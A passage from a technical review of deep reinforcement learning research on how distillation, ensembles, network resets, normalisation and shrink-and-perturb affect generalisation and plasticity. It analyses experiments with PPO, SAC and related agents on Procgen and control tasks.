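ITER alternates distillation with further reinforcement learning. Lyle and colleagues (2022) tested distillation on its own, after reinforcement learning had finished. Their teachers were PPO agents that had trained on only ten levels of each Procgen game. A fresh network learned to match the teacher's action probabilities on stored experience, and its loss included a term for how spread out its own probabilities were. It did not learn a value function or use rewards.

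The students did clearly better than their teachers on unseen levels in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. Distillation made less difference in the other games. With ten training levels, a PPO agent overfits badly even if its data never change, so any method that reduces overfitting could help a lot in this test.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement both to the fixed targets and to the absence of bootstrapping, which they blame for poor generalisation in their analysis of temporal difference learning. The experiment makes both changes at once, so it can't show which matters more. Their tests on Atari games, with DQN agents as teachers, give a hint. One student copied all of the teacher's action values and another copied only its chosen actions. Lyle and colleagues then added random noise to the images or blended pairs of images, and checked whether the networks still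 chose the same actions. Both students were more consistent than the teacher, and the one that copied actions was the most robust to noise. It also matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. Fitting the teacher's final values, even as fixed targets, may therefore pass on some of the teacher's poor generalisation.

ITER's student still bootstraps, because L_TD uses the student's own estimate V_S(s′) throughout the distillation phase. Performance fell when Igl and colleagues removed L_TD and L_PG together. ITER's benefit therefore can't depend on a complete absence of bootstrapped gradients. The student may still get better targets than an agent starting without a teacher, since it learns the broad pattern of values from the teacher from the start.

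### Why any copy might generalise better

ITER reduces non-stationarity and improves generalisation, and Igl and colleagues take this as further evidence that non-stationarity does harm. But they acknowledge that distillation can also help when the training data never change. They cite *Born Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018), which found that a student could reach higher test accuracy than a teacher with the same design on stationary data.

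One explanation is that a teacher's probabilities are easier to learn from than single correct answers. Suppose a teacher gives moving right a probability of 0.60, jumping right 0.35 and moving left 0.05. The student learns that the first two actions are nearly interchangeable here and that the third is a mistake. If the target were only the most probable action, the student would learn that jumping right and moving left are equally wrong. ITER's students receive the full probabilities, so this explanation could apply to them, but not to the image classifiers, which copied only the teacher's top choice.

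A fresh network also starts with small weights, which restores a high effective learning rate. This could help even if the old features were harmless, including when the old network had trained for a long time on fixed data.

### Ensembles and varied data

In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) give an explanation for good generalisation in students that doesn't involve non-stationarity. They find that averaging the outputs of several students (an ensemble) and distilling on a wide variety of states both help.

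The proof concerns tasks in which the situations are transformed versions of one another and the right action stays the same. The example is a robot arm that must bring its hand to a target. The shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target, and the starting pose is always the same relative to it. The agent trains with the shoulder at a few evenly spaced points and must then reach the target from every point on the circle.

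Let J* be the best possible return in the test situations and J_S the return of an ensemble of N students. If the teacher acts perfectly in the training situations, then, with a chosen level of confidence,

J* − J_S ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_S))] · (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

L_R, L_T and L_S limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the students' actions can change when the situation changes slightly. C₁ and C₂ depend on such things as the network's design and the data. The two quantities that an experimenter can improve are κ and N. The number κ measures how far the worst-covered test situation is from its nearest training situation. For the robot arm, it works out as

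κ = 2·sin(φ/2)

where φ is the largest angle between any shoulder position and the nearest one in training. Four training positions leave a largest angle of 45 degrees, so κ is 0.77. Eight positions bring it down to 0.39. Going from one student to 100 cuts the term C₂/√N to a tenth but leaves κC₁ unchanged, so even a huge ensemble can't make up for poor coverage.

The assumptions are severe. The networks must be infinitely wide, and γL_T(1 + L_S) must be less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, for example, L_S must be below about 0.01, so the students' actions could hardly depend on the state. Weltevrede and colleagues also point out that lowering an upper limit on performance loss doesn't guarantee better performance, so they tested the two recommendations with ordinary networks. The table gives their results for the robot arm, averaged over 20 seeds, with κ calculated from the formula.

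| Training positions | κ | Students averaged | Score at training positions | Score at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

The training scores are almost identical, but the test scores range from 0.39 to 1.11. Increasing the number of training positions from four to eight helped more than averaging 100 students.

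The teacher in these runs was a short hand-written program that applied one pair of forces to the joints for 12 steps and another pair afterwards. It had no training history, so distillation had no damage to remove, and all the differences between the students must come from the data and the size of the ensemble. However, the program works equally well wherever the shoulder is, so no student could generalise better than its teacher. The experiment therefore shows what makes one student better than another, but not why a student would outperform the agent it copies.

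In a harder version, the arm's starting pose varied as well. Students that learned from four starting situations scored 0.39 on new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues then added twelve more, using the same four shoulder positions. The score rose to 0.48 when the added poses were rotated copies of the original ones, as the theory requires, and to 0.49 when they were random, so the exact symmetry evidently didn't matter. Both larger datasets differed from the original in size as well as variety.

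Their last experiment is closer to ITER because its teachers were PPO agents. It used Four Rooms, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal through doorways. Each teacher trained on 200 layouts for 8 million steps with Explore-Go. This method begins each episode with up to 50 steps by a separate exploration policy, so the agent starts from more varied places. The teachers scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones.

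Weltevrede and colleagues compared three sets of 500,000 states for distillation: the teacher's ordinary play, its play from the more varied starting places, and an even mix of ordinary play and states that the exploration policy had visited. Both varied sets produced better students than ordinary play, and ten students together beat a single student on every set. Ten students that learned from the varied starting places did significantly better on new layouts than their teacher. Collecting that dataset took only about 12% more steps in the environment than the teacher's training.

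On one of the three sets, a single student scored 0.72 on new layouts and ten students together scored 0.84. The single student had a fresh network, fixed data and fixed targets but still did no better than its teacher, so removing non-stationarity was not enough to improve generalisation in this case. Non-stationarity may do little damage in a small grid world, or Explore-Go may have already prevented most of the damage by varying the early data.

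The proof assumes that the teacher acts perfectly in the training situations but allows it to be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, so a teacher's poor generalisation doesn't affect the limit for its students. This agrees with the reasoning behind ITER. But the limit compares the students with a perfect policy, not with their teacher, so it can't show that distillation improves on the teacher.

### Two agents that copy each other

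Copying can also help when neither network starts afresh. In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained two PPO agents simultaneously on 500 levels of Procgen games. Each agent collected its own experience and learned from its own rewards, with an added penalty for the KL divergence between its policy and the other agent's. Both trained on changing data and bootstrapped targets throughout.

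The paired agents did better on unseen levels than ordinary PPO in every game tested. In BigFish, the score was 0.26 without the penalty and between 7.69 and 16.11 with it, depending on its weight. In Chaser, the score was 0.92 without the penalty and between 4.35 and 5.66 with it. Doubling PPO's network size, batch size or total experience did not produce the same gains.

Xie and colleagues explain the effect with a game about collecting coins. In one agent's data, the coin is always on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan, so the agent could learn to use colour to choose its direction. In the other agent's data, the coin can be on either side whatever the background colour. Training the first agent to agree with the second discourages it from using colour. In the Procgen experiment, though, both agents trained on the same levels, so their data differed only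 because they started with different weights and played differently.

The gains seem to include a better representation. Xie and colleagues froze the encoders of the trained agents and trained a new linear layer on top with PPO for a million steps. On unseen levels of BigFish, the resulting agent scored 22.67 with a paired agent's encoder and 0.19 with an ordinary agent's. In Fruitbot, the scores were 11.22 and −0.39.

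However, the baseline was weak. The agents trained for 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual 200 million at this setting, and a score of 0.26 in BigFish is so low that much of the difference may reflect how fast the agents learned the game. Fruitbot offers better evidence about generalisation, because an enlarged PPO agent nearly matched the paired agents on training levels by the end but stayed far behind on unseen ones. The effect also varied with the algorithm. When Xie and colleagues added the penalty to Simple Policy Optimization, a relative of PPO, scores rose in three games but fell from 2.28 to 1.13 in Fruitbot, though individual runs varied by about as much as that drop.

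This weakens the case that non-stationarity alone explains why ITER works. ITER also trains one network to match the outputs of another that started from different random weights. If agreement between two networks discourages features peculiar to one of them, ITER's students could benefit too. The comparison isn't exact, because a parallel ITER student learns from the teacher's experience and the teacher is never trained to match the student.

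### The useful side of a changing policy

The changes in training data that may damage a network also broaden its experience. A beginner agent trying to reach a door wanders into corners and faces the wrong way, while an expert goes straight through the middle of the room. In an unfamiliar layout, the expert may still take a wrong turn into a corner, and it is more likely to get out if its training included corners.

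According to Weltevrede and colleagues, the overall diversity of an agent's training data, and not only its stationarity, affects how well the agent generalises. They cite Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024), and Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2025). The last of these introduced Explore-Go, which deliberately adds the kind of variety that an agent early in training produces by accident.

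A network could get varied data without drift by training from the start on a mixture of states that beginners and experts visit. Distilling on the mixed dataset in Four Rooms comes close to this. A parallel ITER student, by contrast, trains only on the states its teacher currently visits, so it avoids the early data but never sees many of the states in them. ITER's gains on Procgen suggest that missing those states did little harm there, perhaps because 500 levels supply plenty of variety anyway.

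The sequential version of ITER could keep more varied data by storing older transitions. Igl and colleagues were wary of this because the teacher's outputs may have deteriorated on states it no longer visits. In Four Rooms, half the states in the mixed dataset came from a policy that ignores rewards, and the teacher's outputs on those states were still good enough to improve the students. But Explore-Go had trained that teacher to continue from states where exploration had left it, so its outputs were probably more reliable than an ordinary agent's.

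The variety has to be in the states, not the targets. Weltevrede and colleagues also tried behaviour cloning, in which the student copies the recorded actions instead of the teacher's probabilities. It did much worse on the mixed dataset because half of the recorded actions came from the exploration policy, which earns no reward. Behaviour cloning can do well with suitable data. They cite Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), who found that it generalises about as well as leading methods of offline reinforcement learning, which learn from a fixed dataset without further play. Both approaches use fixed data, so that result can't measure how much drift harms generalisation, but it gives no sign that learning from rewards is necessary to generalise well once the data are fixed.

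### A teacher without the history

Igl and colleagues' agent experiments lack a control that applies the same distillation to a teacher trained without non-stationarity. This control is needed to show that ITER works by removing non-stationarity, because if that teacher's student improved just as much, the benefit would come from distillation itself.

An agent can't learn a game from rewards without changing its policy, but an experimenter could use a finished agent as a fixed teacher. The experimenter would freeze the agent's policy, let it play the training levels, and label each recorded state with the agent's most probable action. A new network would then train on this dataset, whose inputs and targets stay fixed throughout. The labels should be single actions, because training on full probabilities would also give the network one of the ordinary benefits of distillation.

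The experimenter would then distil both the original agent and the new network into fresh students, using the same states, loss and number of updates. For a fair comparison, the two teachers would need similar scores on the training levels. If both students and the new network reached the same score on unseen levels but the original agent scored lower, the agent's training history would be the likely cause of its weakness. If both teachers fell equally short of their students, the training history would not explain the gap.

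This control would not separate the effects of changing data and bootstrapped targets, because the new network has neither. A third teacher could separate them. It would train on states recorded throughout the original agent's training, in the order the agent visited them, but take every label from the finished policy. Its inputs would change over time as the agent's did, while the correct action for each state stayed fixed. If this teacher generalised as poorly as the original agent and gained as much from distillation, changing data alone would be enough to explain ITER's benefit.

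## Overtraining on early experience, and resetting the network

ITER trains a new network to imitate the old network's policy. An agent with a replay buffer can skip this step, because the new network can learn from the stored experience. A reset replaces some or all of the network's weights with random ones, and training then continues from the buffer. Resets often raise the scores of these agents, but researchers disagree about which problem they fix.

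Nearly all of this work measures return on the task the agent trains on, usually controlling a simulated robot. It can show that early training does lasting harm to learning, but it is only indirect evidence about performance in new environments. The agents in this work also do badly in training, whereas the networks Igl and colleagues described do well in training and worse on unseen levels.

### Too many updates on too little data

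Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem after a human tendency to generalise from the first facts in a sequence and pay less attention to later ones. By primacy bias they mean overfitting to early experience that damages the rest of an agent's learning. (Nguyen and colleagues apply the same term to language models.)

A replay buffer makes this more likely because the oldest experience has been in it longest. Suppose that an agent keeps every transition, meaning every recorded step, and makes k updates per step, each on a random batch of B transitions. When the buffer holds t transitions, any one of them turns up kB/t times per step on average. Over a run of T steps, the agent therefore trains on transition number i about

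kB · ln(T/i)

times. With k = 1, B = 256 and a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for the 1,000th transition and 180 times for the 500,000th. With k = 32, the figure for the 1,000th rises to about 57,000. The number k is the replay ratio, and researchers raise it to learn more from each step, which is valuable when experience comes from a real robot. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) reduces the imbalance by giving older transitions a lower chance of selection than newer ones with the same error, but most of the research has changed the network instead.

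Nikishin and colleagues ran two diagnostic experiments with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, such as the force at each joint. SAC's critic learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. The task was quadruped-run, which has a maximum score of 1,000 and comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks.

In the heavy-priming experiment, an agent collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them before going back to normal training at one update per step. It still had not recovered after almost a million further transitions. Nikishin and colleagues tried eleven strengths of weight penalty, and none helped. They acknowledge that nobody would train an agent this way in practice.

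The other experiment used a more realistic setting, in which an agent made nine updates per step throughout training and performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its buffer to a new agent with random weights, whose return rose quickly and approached the best possible. The failed agent had therefore collected adequate data but its network was unable to learn from them, which rules out poor exploration as the cause.

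The result is compatible with Igl and colleagues' objection to retraining a new network on old experience, because the new SAC agent also kept collecting its own experience. It could therefore try any action it overrated and correct its estimates. It could also use the whole buffer from its first update, so it never trained on early experience alone. In that respect it resembles the freshly initialised network in Ash and Adams's image experiments. Neither of the SAC experiments shows what had gone wrong inside the failed network.

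### How resets work

Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting an agent's last few layers to new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. They tested this on three agents, SPR, SAC and DrQ. SPR, a relative of Rainbow, played Atari games with a limit of 100,000 steps per game (the Atari 100k benchmark). SAC and DrQ learned control tasks, SAC from measurements such as joint positions and DrQ from images.

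| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Interval in steps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Each score is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, ranked by score. On the Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. SPR improved in 18 of the 26 games and got worse in the other eight, including Pong, where its score fell from 2.1 to −9.0. Its ordinary mean rose much more than its interquartile mean, from 0.578 to 0.911, but about half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down.

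Keeping the replay buffer through each reset is essential. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time. With the buffer intact, an agent can recover its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. The researchers compare the buffer to a model of the world, which the agent keeps while forgetting how it used to behave.

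How much of the network to reset depends on how hard its features are to relearn. Resetting all of SPR's network clearly lowered its score, presumably because the earlier layers hold visual features that take a long time to learn. SAC has less to relearn because its inputs are already meaningful measurements. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run. In DrQ, the first reset helped most, and resetting the critic mattered more than resetting the actor. New weights drawn with the original random seed worked just as well, so the problem was not unlucky initial weights.

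The SPR result fits awkwardly with the legacy-feature hypothesis. Resetting the final layer leaves the representation unchanged, so it can't remove bad features directly. The different gradients that the new layer sends back through the network may improve the features over time, but the fault could equally lie in how the old final layer used features that were good enough.

### The role of the replay ratio

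The scores above come from the best settings found for each agent, and SAC's best settings differ with and without resets. The next table shows SAC's scores at fixed replay ratios, with targets that look one step ahead.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the usual setting for SAC, resets lowered the score, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 308 to 497 with them). Early experience apparently did little damage at this setting, or at least less than the resets did. Resets help mainly by making high replay ratios usable. SAC's best score with resets, 656, came from nine updates per step and three-step targets, so the gain over the score of 501 without resets also reflects about nine times as many updates.

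Ordinary regularisation did not have the same effect. SAC scored 501 without it, but at best 412 with a weight penalty and 219 with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training.

### Runaway value estimates

Nikishin and colleagues noticed that some of their failing agents had extremely high value estimates, which resets also corrected. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* that such estimates are a major cause of the early failure, and that much of it is not due to overfitting.

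The problem starts with the critic's target, r + γQ(s′, a′). The state s′ comes from the buffer, but the current policy chooses a′, which the agent may never have tried in that state, so the critic has to extrapolate its value. The actor makes the error worse because it is trained to choose actions with high critic values, which favours actions the critic overestimates.

A small error in the critic's estimates can become very large. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the critic rates untried actions 1% above recorded ones, each target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.01 × Q, and the estimates settle at 10,000. If the error is 2%, the multiplier is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, which is greater than 1, so the estimates grow without limit. An agent that tried the overrated action would discover the mistake, but during priming the agent collects no new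 experience.

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on finger-spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally, with five runs per condition. The value estimates started at a reasonable level but rose enormously during priming, even for the states and actions in the buffer. Overfitting alone would not explain such large errors, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on the data it has memorised.

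Agents with more priming took longer to start learning, but they could still recover. In some runs the critic's representation collapsed onto a few directions and the agent got stuck, which may be what happened in the original experiment. The experiments used different tasks and amounts of data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the newer one makes it doubtful that heavy priming always does permanent damage.

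Two further tests support this account of the cause. When Hussing and colleagues made the actor stay close to recorded actions during priming, the estimates grew much less, though they still grew. They also replaced the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's updates by a running average of its squared gradients. With plain gradient descent and momentum the growth almost disappeared, and with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's scaling, it was even larger. (This held for one type of hidden unit. With the standard type, plain gradient descent made the actor unstable.)

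Their remedy is a one-line change to the critic. If φ(s, a) is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the weights of the final layer, the critic computes

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

The division gives the representation a length of 1, so no estimate can exceed ‖w‖ in size, and the earlier layers can no longer inflate the values by producing larger outputs. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change began learning at once, and its values were about the right size. It had received as many updates on the same small dataset as the failing agents, so heavy training on early data was not enough to stop it from learning.

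Hussing and colleagues then compared agents on 15 control tasks, with ten runs each and no priming. Normalisation clearly improved SAC without resets at both 8 and 32 updates per step. At 8 updates, the normalised agent matched, on average, the standard network with resets at 32. On a set of harder tasks that involve controlling a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy. Resets can't help much if the agent never collects useful experience between them. The normalised agent learned well on these tasks even at one update per step.

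### What remains of the overfitting explanation

Nikishin and colleagues were right that the problem was in the network, not the data, and that heavy early training can greatly impair an agent's learning. For SAC, though, diverging value estimates explain the worst failures better than overfitting does. The emphasis on early experience also looks too narrow, because Hussing and colleagues saw values diverge at arbitrary points in training with 32 updates per step on humanoid-run.

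Some of the benefit of resets is still unexplained. The normalised agents did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting only the actor made up much of the difference. Resetting both actor and critic gave the best average scores. Hussing and colleagues suspect problems with the actor and with exploration. In hopper-hop, resets may have helped because SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which can make its value estimates too pessimistic and limit exploration. A normalised agent with one critic beat full resets on that task, but using a single critic made learning unstable in some others.

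Overfitting may also matter more in Atari games, which Hussing and colleagues did not test. Resets improved SPR by up to 40% when its targets used 20 steps of real rewards, but not at all when they used three. Longer targets depend less on the agent's own estimates. With γ = 0.99, the estimate after 20 steps has a weight of 0.82, so the loop in the constructed example would die out. Longer targets are also noisier, so the network has more noise to overfit.

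In a follow-up, *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) directly measured the critic's errors on untried actions. While training an agent to make a simulated dog walk, they held back 5% of its transitions, then returned the simulator to those states and let the current policy act. The critic was less accurate on the held-back transitions than on its training data, and even less accurate on the policy's new actions. This is a failure to generalise to new actions in familiar situations rather than to new environments.

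Voelcker and colleagues eliminated the early overestimates by training a second network to predict the outcome of each action, and using it to generate 5% of every training batch with actions from the current policy. At 8 updates per step, adding resets then barely improved the agent, while BRO, a competing algorithm designed around resets, did poorly without them. Generating data with random actions did not help, so extra data alone can't explain the improvement. They found no sign of primacy bias in their agent on these tasks, though they don't rule it out elsewhere.

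Weight growth is a third possible cause. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025) studied CrossQ, a relative of SAC with batch normalisation. On one task, raising the replay ratio from 1 to 5 made learning unreliable although the critic's errors stayed fairly steady, so runaway values don't seem to explain that failure. The weights grew faster at the higher ratio, which lowers the effective learning rate. Keeping the hidden layers' weights at a fixed size made training stable. Over 25 tasks, the agent with fixed-size weights, using 5 updates per step and no resets, was competitive with BRO at 10 updates per step.

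Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the size of both the weights and the features in a network called SimbaV2. Across 57 control tasks, its score rose from 0.892 to 0.911 when they increased the replay ratio from 2 to 8. On the hardest tasks, resets slightly lowered its score, although they helped its predecessor, Simba. This supports the idea that normalisation can replace resets, but because SimbaV2 limits both weight growth and feature size, we can't tell from these results which of the two problems resets had been fixing. Simba's effective learning rate also fell in its output layers but rose in the earlier ones, so shrinking updates explain at most part of the problem.

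### Noise, and when the damage occurs

An agent that gives too much weight to early samples can't average out random noise as well as one that weighs all its experience equally should, so resets should help more as noise increases. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested this prediction in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC for a million steps on humanoid-walk, quadruped-run and walker-run, adding noise to either observations or actions. They compared the standard agent with agents that used resets, layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within each layer to a standard range) or both. Each combination had five runs at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8.

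All three remedies improved the final scores on humanoid-walk and quadruped-run but not on the easier walker-run. Across the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted, but not with action noise. Resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise, which is surprising if the two methods repair different faults. Under action noise, the combination did better. At the highest observation noise, all four versions of the agent did about equally well on humanoid-walk.

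Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured plasticity during training, in the sense of fitting new data and not generalising from them. At intervals they gave a copy of the critic new targets, made by adding a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of its current outputs, and trained it for a fixed number of updates. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this removes:

P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

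A critic that cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. On the two harder tasks with high observation noise and four updates per step, most of the plasticity loss came very early in training. Plasticity dropped again after each reset, but less each time, and with resets alone the drops eventually became negligible. One possible reason is that a network reset late in training relearns from a large and varied buffer, whereas the original network started with only data from an unskilled agent.

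They conclude that unstable values are the dominant failure in the most difficult settings, and that losing plasticity usually causes a more gradual decline. The evidence for this is mixed. The standard agent's values grew uncontrollably on quadruped-run at the highest observation noise, and it never recovered. But it also did badly on humanoid-walk under the same conditions, without a comparable rise in its values. Nikishin and colleagues ran both of their diagnostic experiments on quadruped-run, so runaway values could well have contributed to their results.

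Loss of plasticity didn't always accompany poor performance. On walker-run, noise made the critics more plastic on average, and agents with more plastic critics had slightly lower final scores. On quadruped-run, failing agents had usually lost most of their plasticity, but the correlation doesn't show whether the plasticity loss or the failure came first.

### Two networks that take turns

A freshly reset policy acts almost at random until it has relearned the task, which could be dangerous for a real robot. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026; first appeared December 2025) avoids this by keeping two networks that both train on the same buffer, with only one acting at a time. At fixed intervals the acting network gets new random weights and the other takes over, so a reset network always has time to train before it acts.

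For each network to make U updates between its resets, the networks have to swap every U/(kN) steps, where k is the replay ratio and N is the number of networks. Maheshwari and colleagues set U to 200,000. With two networks and four updates per step, they swap every 25,000 steps, and each network has made 100,000 updates by the time it takes over.

The table compares AltNet with SAC, standard resets and Reset Deep Ensembles (RDE), which also resets its networks in turn but sometimes lets a newly reset one choose the action. It shows the average return over the whole of training on four control tasks, which both drops during training and poor final performance reduce.

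| Updates per step | SAC | Standard resets | RDE | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

AltNet's confidence interval was entirely above SAC's in six of the eight combinations of task and replay ratio, above that of standard resets in five, and above RDE's in two. Small differences are weak evidence, because the paper's tables disagree on some entries. For example, AltNet's score on the hopper task at one update per step is 249 in one table and 216 in another. Shrinking AltNet's two networks so that together they had as many weights as SAC's single network made almost no difference.

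Resets can help on some tasks even at one update per step. On quadruped-run, standard resets raised SAC's average from 377 to 568, though on the cheetah task they lowered it from 616 to 530. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets lowered performance on average at this ratio, but some tasks may still have improved substantially.

Maheshwari and colleagues also stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps on quadruped-run, when its performance had almost levelled off, and performance then declined. By then the networks had relearned from a buffer that held plenty of skilled play, so a beginner's data is unlikely to be the only source of the damage. Cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 also lowered the score.

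PPO is harder to reset because it has no buffer from which a reset network could relearn. On a simulated four-legged ant task, PPO's return rose and then declined over 10 million steps, and standard resets made it collapse. AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's return and held it, because the learning network trained on the acting network's latest experience. This resembles the parallel version of ITER without the copying. The experiment covered only one task, and Maheshwari and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean continued improvement in training, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would cope better with a new environment. Resetting only a PPO agent's final layer is a milder option, since it leaves the representation in place.

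## Adding new levels in stages, and regularising the network

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested nine remedies on PPO agents, including resetting the final layer. PPO keeps no store of old experience to retrain on, so a remedy has to repair the network without erasing what the agent has learned. The study also scored the agents on levels they had never played, which most research on resets does not do.

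### Ten rounds of training

Most of the experiments use a small maze on a grid, or gridworld. The agent starts in the centre and has 100 steps to collect blue jewels, worth 1 point each, while avoiding red ones, which cost a point. Each level has its own arrangement of walls and jewels. Juliani and Ash trained agents for ten rounds of 20,000 iterations, with 100 levels per round and five random seeds per method. A round was long enough for an agent to finish learning its first 100 levels. Between rounds, they changed the training data in one of three ways:

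- Shuffled pixels: they rearranged the agent's view, in a new way for each round.
- Replaced levels: they swapped the 100 levels for 100 new ones.
- Added levels: they kept the old levels and added 100 new ones, so the last round had 1,000.

A warm-started agent kept its weights throughout. For comparison, a reset agent received entirely new weights at the start of each round. The reported scores are changes since the end of the first round, so a score of zero means the agent performed as well at the end of the last round as at the end of the first.

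### Added levels as a test of the claim

When new levels were added in stages, the warm-started agent finished with a higher training score than the reset agent but a lower score on unseen levels. Igl and colleagues predicted much the same pattern.

This comes close to a direct test of their claim. In the last round, both agents train on the same 1,000 levels with the same algorithm, but only the warm-started agent begins with weights trained in the first nine rounds. It has had ten times as much training, so too little training can't explain a lower score on unseen levels. The early rounds had fewer levels, but those levels weren't misleading, because all the levels come from the same random generator.

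The evidence is weak, however. The p-values are 0.26 for the difference on unseen levels and 0.38 for the difference in training, so chance could easily have produced both differences. With five runs per agent, a difference must be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. The warm-started agent was significantly worse than the reset agent only with shuffled pixels, both in training (p = 0.04) and on unseen levels (p = 0.02).

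Ash and Adams had found a clearer effect in a similar experiment with images. They gave a ResNet 1,000 more CIFAR-10 pictures at a time and trained it to convergence after each addition. This warm-started network did worse on new pictures than one retrained from scratch, and the gap widened as the dataset grew.

Uneven practice is another possible explanation for the gridworld result. If the agent plays all available levels equally often, the first 100 levels receive

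20,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 58,600

iterations of training over the ten rounds, and the last 100 receive 2,000. The reset agent's final network has spent 2,000 iterations on each group. The warm-started agent could therefore have overfitted the oldest levels simply by playing them so much. An agent that trained on all 1,000 levels for 200,000 iterations would show how much harm comes from long training alone, but neither of the two agents in the comparison did that.

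Adding levels in rounds also differs from the changes an agent's own policy causes, because the experimenter decides when the data change, and they change abruptly. Liu and Mou found that abrupt changes damaged a network's ability to fit new data more than gradual ones did, so the rounds may exaggerate the harm. But they may also understate it, because 100 random levels are a fair sample of the game, whereas a beginner's experience over-represents the parts that are easy to reach.

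The reset agent's data also change as its policy improves, because it starts each round untrained. Any harm this change causes affects both agents and, even if large, doesn't show up in the difference between them. The comparison therefore measures only the additional harm from earlier rounds.

### How each remedy changes the network

Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams devised for warm starts, makes all the weights smaller and adds random noise to them:

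θ ← λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. Shrinking does surprisingly little damage to what a network has learned. In a network with L layers, standard ReLU units (which output zero for negative signals and pass on positive ones unchanged) and no bias terms, it multiplies all the final scores by λ^L. Their order stays the same, so the network still prefers the same answer but is less confident. With four layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink to 13% of their former size. A policy that chose between two actions with probabilities of 95% and 5% would then choose them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Real networks usually have bias terms, but in a simple network that had them, Ash and Adams saw accuracy fall only when λ was below 0.6.

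They think the method works by balancing the gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old pictures, so those pictures produce small gradients, while the new ones produce large gradients. Making the network less confident raises its loss on the old pictures, so they influence training again. In the experiment with 1,000 pictures at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch and took much less time. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem.

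Shrinking the network's weights has an added drawback for an agent, because its value estimates shrink too and the critic has to relearn their scale. The policy also becomes more random, so the agent explores more.

Juliani and Ash used a version with a single setting, β:

θ ← (1 − β)θ + βθ_new

where θ_new is a fresh set of random starting weights. They applied it once per round with β = 0.5. They also tested a continuous form, soft shrink-and-perturb, which applies the same rule after every update with β = 0.000001. This form doesn't need to detect when the data have changed, which makes it a better fit for policy-driven change.

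The two forms differ in more than timing. If training did nothing else to the weights, applying the rule repeatedly would leave them with a random spread of

√(β / (2 − β))

times the spread of ordinary starting weights. This is 58% for β = 0.5 but only 0.07% for β = 0.000001. The continuous form therefore adds almost no randomness and acts mainly as a steady pull towards zero. Ash and Adams had pointed out that shrinking the weights at every step resembles an ordinary weight penalty.

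A weight penalty adds a term to the loss that training minimises. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* gives the two common kinds as

(α/2)‖θ‖² and (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

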